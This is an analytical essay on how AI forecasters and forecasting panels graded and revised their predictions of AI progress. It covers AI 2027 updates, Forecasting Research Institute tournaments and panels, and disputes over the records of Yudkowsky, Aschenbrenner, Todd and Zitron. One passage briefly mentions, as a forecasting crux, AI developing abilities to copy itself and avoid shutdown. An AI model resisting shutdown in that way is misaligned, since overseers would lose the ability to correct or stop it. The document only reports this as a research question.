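By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who had worked on the original timelines, had always expected it to take longer. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) says that during 2025 the others moved towards its own date of 2032.

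### Marking their own predictions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events up to the end of 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The best AI score on a test of fixing software bugs rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, but they had predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they expected.

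The forecasters graded themselves fairly strictly. Averaging all 15 predictions equally would have given a pace of 75%, but seven were about computing power, so they averaged by category and got a lower figure. They also reported that time horizons were slightly ahead of a typical fast run of their model but at only 66% of the pace in a graph they had published. The two comparisons differed because the graph contained an error.

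Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the grade to make new forecasts. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Ehrlich also said he had been wrong only about timing, but he named no new date for metal prices to rise, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo gave dates that others can check. Their calculation still assumes that events will happen in the scenario's order, which is the part with the least evidence.

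In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The new estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the group left out some old predictions, including those about mid-2025 test scores, which had done badly. Dropping them makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it also raises the average.

The worst miss in August was on public attention to AI. The survey the forecasters had chosen showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but people rarely question their choice of measure when the results support their predictions. The forecasters more readily conceded that the scenario's events for mid-2026 looked like "more of a miss", since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as described.

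Single events in a story are even easier to grade generously. FutureSearch lists striking parallels between the story and real events, such as an AI that became a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to code, but admits that it can't measure how many of the story's details were right.

### Earlier dates again

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates for the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. FutureSearch moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031.

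New measurements showed that the fast trend had continued, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had no measurement of where that threshold was. At a steady four months per doubling, lowering it brings the date forward by about six months. The same model had already helped to shorten his doubling time, so he may have counted some of its performance twice.

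In August 2026 the group kept its time-horizon method but added two others. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or how sharply the trend will accelerate, and titotal had criticised the model on much the same grounds a year before. One new method extends the growth of AI companies' revenue, and the other extends "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead gave most weight to uplift.

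In a simplified version of the uplift method, the gain above normal speed doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently made programmers twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date in the spring of 2028. The threshold is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the starting point is much less certain. Kokotajlo regarded a speed-up of 1.04 as roughly the lowest possible, because a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2 and METR thought its own result too low. Starting from 1.04, the same sum gives 44 months and a date in 2030. Anthropic's staff, on the other hand, had reported an average speed-up of 4 in a survey.

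Kokotajlo had already written in December 2025 that uplift would be a much better trend to extend if the data existed, so it would be unfair to accuse him of choosing it because it gave the answer he wanted. But he was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. He had chosen the numbers for all three, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasters.

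The group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the numbers, although they had tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before settling on his numbers.

| Change | What changed | Effect on dates |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections after the 2025 critiques | Mostly the method | About two years later in one version |
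| Research and experiments, December 2025 | The method | About three years later |
| Growth rates and other estimates, December 2025 | Inputs | About two years later |
| Doubling time and threshold, April 2026 | Inputs, one of them a matter of judgement | About a year and a half earlier |
| Uplift and revenue, August 2026 | The method | Slightly earlier overall |

The 2025 corrections overlap with the December model, since both include the same coding mistake, so their effects don't add up.

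The AI Futures Project has changed its methods repeatedly, sometimes giving up its own headline forecast as a result. It has kept a more general approach, which it shares with Cotra, of finding a trend, guessing the threshold that matters and reading off the date when the trend reaches it. Keeping this approach is reasonable while none of the predicted dates has arrived, but each new trend requires guessing a new threshold.

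The August update also made clear that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If governments slow development, a late arrival won't count against the model. That is fair because the group stated this assumption in advance, but the group will need to say how much of any delay the slowdown caused.

By late November 2026 the group had published no newer timelines update. Kokotajlo's August figures imply that programmers will work about six times as fast with AI by August 2027. He and his critics would have to agree on how to measure that speedup before they could test the forecast, since the staff survey and the METR study already give conflicting results for 2026.

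## Superforecasters and expert panels after underestimating AI

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a few people who can revise their model whenever they like. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, puts the same questions to large groups and scores the answers, sometimes years later. Outsiders can then see whether a whole group erred in the same direction and what its members did next.

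From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. Although participants could earn bonuses for arguments that persuaded others, few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

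Some participants later blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads with teammates, most of them anonymous, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details were hard to remember. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### Four surprises about AI

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

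| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, their joint probability would be about 65 times as high on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four came largely from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The two groups' average probabilities differ by a factor of only about 2.5. The strength of the evidence that the experts understood AI progress better is probably between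 those two ratios, and closer to 2.5.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The superforecasters were closer each time, so the caution that hurt their AI forecasts helped them here. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A superforecaster could therefore reasonably stay cautious about technology in general, but would find that caution harder to defend on AI.

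Individual participants did not beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. But Tetlock's political experts had also been less accurate than simple extrapolation, and these participants included people chosen for their skill at forecasting.

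### Why both sides could keep their methods

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and found correlations that were all close to zero. A superforecaster who misjudged the AI benchmarks can therefore say that the mistake is no reason to worry more about extinction, because more accurate participants were no more worried. An expert can reply that superforecasters' excellent records on short-term questions are no reason to trust their low estimates. Both are right, so the correlations don't require either of them to change their views.

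But the correlations might have been close to zero even if skill and views about risk were related. Suppose the true correlation between them is 0.3, and only a fifth of the variation in scores reflects skill, with luck causing the rest. The correlation that the institute should expect to see is

0.3 × √0.2 ≈ 0.13

With 169 people, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.08 in either direction, so the institute could easily have missed this correlation. More questions would help only if they covered different topics, because forecasts that fail together add little information.

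Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned about this problem before the tournament began, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which described the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Because they raised the problem in advance, it is a fairer excuse than the ones Tetlock collected from political experts. It also applies equally to estimates of 1% and 6%, so it should make people less sure of both.

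### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more conversation. Its paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover.

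For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible, most of them due to be resolved by 2030. In one illustration, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and finds an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average is still 25%, as it must be for a consistent forecaster.

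The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics, so the concerned group's estimate went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. Even this small change was partly a response to news. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

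Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

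The tournament's failed AI forecasts did little to settle the argument about extinction, partly because that argument depended only weakly on how fast many AI abilities progressed. Both the concerned group and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Severe outcomes included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction.

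The underlying disagreement was about method. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, which drove many large mammals to extinction, and they were more willing to accept where such arguments led. The institute suggested studying whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. Such a study would at least test the two methods, which another eight weeks of discussion probably wouldn't do.

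The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how persuadable most forecasters are. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had also suggested some of the concerned participants.

### How far forecasts moved by 2026

The institute now runs a standing survey, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of these people did not take part in 2022, so the survey can show whether opinion has shifted but not whether those who underestimated AI in 2022 learned from their mistake.

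In the summer of 2025, panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Panelists answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

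About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. One point on this scale separates credit cards from electricity, so some of the 74% may have changed their minds considerably. But nearly as many people made big moves down as up, which suggests that some of the movement came from people answering a vague question differently on a different day.

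The superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did. They had underestimated AI by more in 2022, so a larger revision made sense. Between the two sets of forecasts, the institute published its scoring of the tournament, and AI companies released much stronger models. The averages can't show which of these caused the revisions.

The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved less than they seem to have. In 2022, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In 2026, the median superforecaster's date for AGI was 2047, and the median expert's was 2050. The 13-year difference between the superforecasters' dates overstates the shift because the two forecasts used different definitions and the 2026 dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute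 defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the median panelist thought it only 80% likely to arrive by then. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% at the date by which AGI has a 62.5% chance of existing if it arrives before 2100 (50% divided by 80%). For the experts, that date is about 2057 or 2058, between their median of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. The superforecasters' overall 50% date is also later than 2047.

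### A year-end forecast nearly reached in May

The panel's short-term forecasts are a clearer sign that forecasters still underestimate AI. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the amount the median expert expected.

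A single measurement can land above a trend, but the forecast also assumed slower growth than the existing trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland were using doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, which would give roughly 5.5 to 6.5 hours by the end of the year.

The median expert forecast for eight-hour tasks was 2030. Combined with the year-end forecast, this implies that each doubling after 2026 will take about three years. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps nobody on the panel believed exactly this. Progress might also slow, for example because of a shortage of money or chips. But trend extrapolation had been hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, and a forecast of such a sharp break from a trend needs strong evidence.

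An earlier survey had a similar result. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the test had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller advance than it seemed. Even so, the five-year forecast was met within a few weeks, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

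If forecasters come to expect faster AI progress, their own figures suggest that they should also raise their estimates of risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Someone who accepted those figures, considered only those two scenarios and raised the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 40% would have to raise their estimate of the risk from 2.8% to 5.2%.

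### What forecasters say about how they forecast

A forecaster can change a predicted date without changing the method behind it, so their written reasons are better evidence of whether the method changed. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains his reasons at length in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He predicts what share of American ride-hailing trips will be in self-driving cars. The share was 0.27% in late 2024, and he doubled it every year to get 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, and Mayland suspected that experts were giving too little weight to regulation and physical obstacles.

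Mayland also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved only one of them, but he put the chance at 40% by 2030, about twice the panel's median. The biggest influence on him was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be about a year and a half from solving one. Mayland then did a "pre-mortem", which means imagining that the forecast has failed and asking why. He decided that he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it.

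He gave only 2% for 2027 because the institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after a solution is published. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count, however good AI became afterwards. Reading the rules closely is a forecasting skill, but someone who thought AI would never solve such a problem would have given much the same figure.

Mayland's approach allows for correction because in the pre-mortem he asks which way he is likely to be wrong. But he does not say he changed the approach after superforecasters underestimated AI, and other panelists forecast half his figure for 2030.

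Superforecasters have also had to consider whether AI will outperform their own method. The institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with superforecasters' forecasts from 2024. In early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat those forecasts by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) stresses that many of them thought such a result would mean little. They objected that the benchmark relies heavily on data-rich questions about weather, sport and finance, and that with so many AI systems taking part, one would eventually succeed by luck.

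Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in this argument. The objections are still reasonable, and it counts in their favour that the forecasters made them before losing. Researchers can also test them by having people and AI answer the same new geopolitical questions at the same time. Results from elsewhere may weaken the argument. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder whose AI reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months.

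### When a forecaster need not update

Some failed predictions give little reason to change the method behind them. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through posts on X and a monthly AI newsletter, had predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. Half of them expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030, so they were much more optimistic about AI's abilities than the expert panel. Cotra, whose Bio Anchors model had predicted slower progress, came third.

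Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column of the table shows how many of those ranges did.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
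| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Epoch AI's reviewer wrote that forecasters as a whole should not "update much" after overestimating the software score. The reviewer argued that their reasons for expecting fast progress had been good and that the shortfall might be chance. Together, the models Epoch AI had run had solved 87% of the problems at least once. That advice seems right for a miss of seven points when most of the ranges contained the result. It would not justify ignoring all the results, and the reviewer did not suggest that. On Cybench, which forecasters had underestimated by 20 points, the reviewer blamed some forecasters' reasoning, including a failure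 to extend existing trends.

The revenue forecast combined an outdated input with a larger error in method, the assumed growth rate. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains a small part of the miss.

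The reviewer also made a forecast in May 2025, expecting the FrontierMath score to pass 50% easily and considering even 75% a reasonable prediction. The reviewer admits two mistakes in reasoning. The first was assuming that problems hard for people would be hard for AI in the same order. The second was reacting too strongly when one new model raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, which is the opposite of the usual failure to update. Other forecasters made the second mistake too, and their median went from about 30% below the eventual result before that model appeared to about 10% above it afterwards.

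People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Short-term results did not separate the two camps in the 2022 tournament either. The camps can agree about test scores, because someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that AI will take decades to do most jobs.

### A misreported question

The panel's organisers have had to respond to criticism of their method. Their 2025 report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but they had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events, not how likely rapid progress was. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the problem, and titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

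Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert also thinks that the panel would recognise rapid progress nine times in ten, and would wrongly report it one time in five if progress had been slower. The chance that the panel's verdict will be "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

A prediction about the panel can therefore differ a lot from a belief about AI. The actual question was even further removed from such beliefs, because it asked for a share of panelists rather than a probability. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it, and titotal thinks others probably did too.

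The organisers corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". They kept the practice of asking people to predict the panel's verdict. They argued that nobody can score a belief about whether progress was "rapid" unless someone rules on it, and that the whole panel is a better judge than any one member. They also said that the report's five main findings did not depend on this question. titotal found these points reasonable but wanted the organisers to also ask the experts for their own beliefs.

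The organisers conceded an error and kept the method, but they gave reasons that critics could examine and changed what they had published. They still use panel verdicts. In the spring of 2026, they asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100, a clearer question than the one about shares. The median answer was 80%, and the institute reported it under the heading "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", which again presents a forecast about the panel as one about AI.

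## Disputes over individual AI forecasters' records

The expert panel answers questions that have written rules and deadlines. Most AI forecasters instead make their predictions in essays, talks and social media posts, so a reviewer has to decide later which sentences were predictions and what would have counted as success.

Reviewers have done this for people with opposite views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the critic of Bio Anchors, thinks AI is almost certain to kill everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI could be doing AI researchers' work by 2027. Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AGI, argued in March 2025 that it had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, thinks the AI industry is a bubble.

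### Who chose the predictions

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that readers should trust Yudkowsky's estimates no more than those of any other intelligent person who has studied AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel gave six examples from Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel counted these two as fairly clear misses. In three others, Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had trusted an argument too much. The sixth was that Yudkowsky had not publicly reckoned with his mixed record.

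Garfinkel called his six examples of Yudkowsky's bad predictions "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. The six could come from a total of eight predictions or eighty, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. They can still correct the impression of a reader who has heard only about his successes, which was Garfinkel's reason for listing them.

Yudkowsky's defenders compared his nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. The forecast is relevant because it closely resembles the one Yudkowsky now makes about AI, but it is one case, and the two forecasts are more than twenty years apart.

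*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed Todd's own forecasts along with other people's. Some of Todd's were answers to questions from the expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd did not write those questions, so there was less room to pick flattering ones.

Luu (2026), a critic of Zitron, tried to limit the effect of bias when reviewing his record. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* begins by disclosing possible biases, including ordinary index funds and a failed interview at an AI lab. It then examines one arbitrarily chosen talk in detail before going through a longer list of predictions. Luu chose Zitron because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. The blogger Nick Heer, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, points out that AI has better-qualified and more accurate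 critics. Zitron's mistakes are therefore weak evidence about AI scepticism in general, just as Yudkowsky's are weak evidence about the many other researchers who worry about AI.

In mid-2026, a reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum published a scorecard for Aschenbrenner's essay. The reviewer, who runs a website that tracks the essay's predictions, rated three of eight major claims on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The reviewer warned that specific, numerical claims are the easiest to grade, so graders tend to neglect claims about strategy that may matter more.

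### Claims without dates or numbers

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 (2022) argued that a real record requires predictions that are stated in advance, clear enough for people to agree on whether they came true, assigned probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck. Jotto999 complained that Yudkowsky met none of these conditions for AI timelines, yet mocked users of the forecasting site Metaculus for moving their AGI date earlier in response to news he said he had already allowed for. Jotto999 compared him to a pundit who constantly warns of a recession, never names a date, and claims credit whenever the market falls.

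Yudkowsky replied that he had made a successful prediction. In April 2022 he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, which implied that it would move again, and a month later it did. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, answered that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A third noted that such a volatile forecast was likely to fall by five years at some point in the next three years anyway. The Metaculus date later went from June 2036 to July 2043 and back to March 2038, so even a large move towards Yudkowsky's view was weak evidence for it.

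Zitron's claims have the same fault. In the November 2024 talk that Luu examined, he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. This is how their revenue grew compared with a year earlier:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14% | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 15% | 17% | 18% |

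Luu concedes that someone could say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet, and rejects this defense as contrary to the spirit of Zitron's claim. Luu seems right, because Zitron was describing companies already desperate for growth.

In November 2026 Zitron, in *Premium*, complained that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He has a point, because an investor can correctly see that a share is overpriced without knowing when the price will fall, as one of Yudkowsky's defenders also noted. But markets eventually fall whether or not anyone understands them. If a crash has a 15% chance of happening in any year, the chance of at least one is 56% over five years and 80% over ten. A critic who predicts a crash without a date will probably be right eventually, so being right shows very little skill.

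The one "wrong" verdict against Aschenbrenner also depends on how one reads a vague claim. He expected open-source AI to fade and American companies to keep a lasting lead through secret methods. By mid-2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were about three to six months behind. A defender can say he meant only that the very best models would stay private, which they did. The reviewer instead read the essay as a careful reader would have in 2024. When a reader objected that this was not a clear miss, the reviewer agreed that the margin wasn't huge but kept the verdict. The reviewer had also said that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse it.

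Even a specific prediction can be open to dispute. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes Jack Gallagher's bet that within a year "we mostly don't use Adam anymore", referring to a standard algorithm for training AI models. A rival algorithm became popular and was used to train two well-known models, so the reviewer marked the forecast partially correct. Gallagher called the result more mixed than expected. A different reading of "we" or "mostly" could have changed the grade.

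Reviewers have the most freedom when they judge a long debate, because they can make either side the winner by choosing which statements to count. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a small team could suddenly build an AI that took over the world, and he later said that he had come off better. Hanson had expected AI to make use of CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could make use of ordinary writing, and the opposite happened. But Yudkowsky had imagined a few programmers in a basement with little computing power, and the leading AI projects now cost billions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, judged Yudkowsky's view better overall but thought Hanson had come out ahead on several important points.

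### A bet with a clear result

Yudkowsky made one AI forecast that anyone can score, in a bet with Christiano on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In 2025, Google and OpenAI announced systems that reached the standard, solving five of the six problems.

Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that the other forecaster had. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be the better judge should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. His 16% was also closer to the outcome than the average forecasts of the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament, though he too had thought a gold medal unlikely.

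Before the result was known, Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution. The five problems that the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With a different set of problems, the bet could easily have gone the other way.

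### Judging the reasons as well as the results

Since a forecaster's record doesn't always reflect the quality of their reasoning, Luu also checked Zitron's arguments. Zitron cited a fall in Facebook's users as evidence that Meta was dying. He apparently relied on an outside company's estimates, and Meta's own figures showed no lasting fall. He also blamed one executive for damaging Google's search engine, but even if he was right, Google could still have grown through YouTube and its cloud business. Luu concluded that Zitron's reasoning was poor regardless of what the companies later earned.

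The journalist Kelsey Piper objects to how Ed Zitron combines his arguments. In *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, she describes "layers of skepticism" in which he doubts that AI is useful, that its revenue is real and that companies will build the planned data centres. Having several arguments is reasonable if each could stand alone. But when one fails, confidence in the conclusion should fall too, and someone with enough other arguments may never notice this.

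Garfinkel judged Yudkowsky's reasons in the same way. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky based part of his argument on the fact that a person's genes take up less than a gigabyte of data. Garfinkel replied that a short program might be enough for human-level intelligence and still need enormous computing power. This is a good criticism, but judging reasons involves the reviewer's own opinions in a way that checking the nanotechnology date did not. Yudkowsky and many other researchers still accept some of the arguments that Garfinkel counted against him.

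The scorecard for Aschenbrenner's essay mostly covered results, but the reviewer asked how the one wrong prediction affected the rest of the essay. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to guard its AI laboratories' secrets to keep its lead. If rivals can catch up within months anyway, secrecy does much less to preserve that lead. The wrong prediction therefore hurts his argument more than three correct ones about computing power, investment and test scores help it.

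### What each side conceded

Todd conceded the most. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd blamed two errors of method. The first was assuming a rate of progress halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The second was treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4% because both are two points, when steady progress would have meant doubling from 10% to 20%. Todd says forecasts made after correcting these errors were more accurate.

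These admissions were useful but also easy to make, because faster progress supports Todd's argument that AGI might arrive by 2030. Yudkowsky made a similar concession about Metaculus when he admitted that he had again understated his position. It is harder for a forecaster to admit having overestimated progress. Todd did say that one forecast, of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, might prove too high.

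Todd was arguably too harsh about another forecast, a 7% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027. OpenAI published an AI-written solution to one in September 2026, and Todd called the estimate "woefully off", which is true of it as a judgement about AI. But if the forecast was an answer to the expert panel's question, it would be scored against the official answer for 2027, which will still be no because the prize has a two-year waiting period. Its squared error would then be 0.005 rather than 0.86.

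Todd also found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. Calling an error of up to a factor of three slight seems generous, though it was proportionally smaller than Todd's own error on FrontierMath. AI came close to Todd's 2030 figure in about 13 months, at least four times sooner than forecast. If the leaders keep making the same error, their method is at fault, but readers can correct for it.

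On his website, Yudkowsky disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. In his 2021 essay on biological timelines, he discussed his teenage forecasts through an imaginary conversation and noted that almost nobody in 1999 attached probabilities to predictions. Garfinkel wanted him to go further and explain how the failed ones had changed his forecasts about AI. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had admitted the early errors and could hardly be expected to recant arguments he still believed.

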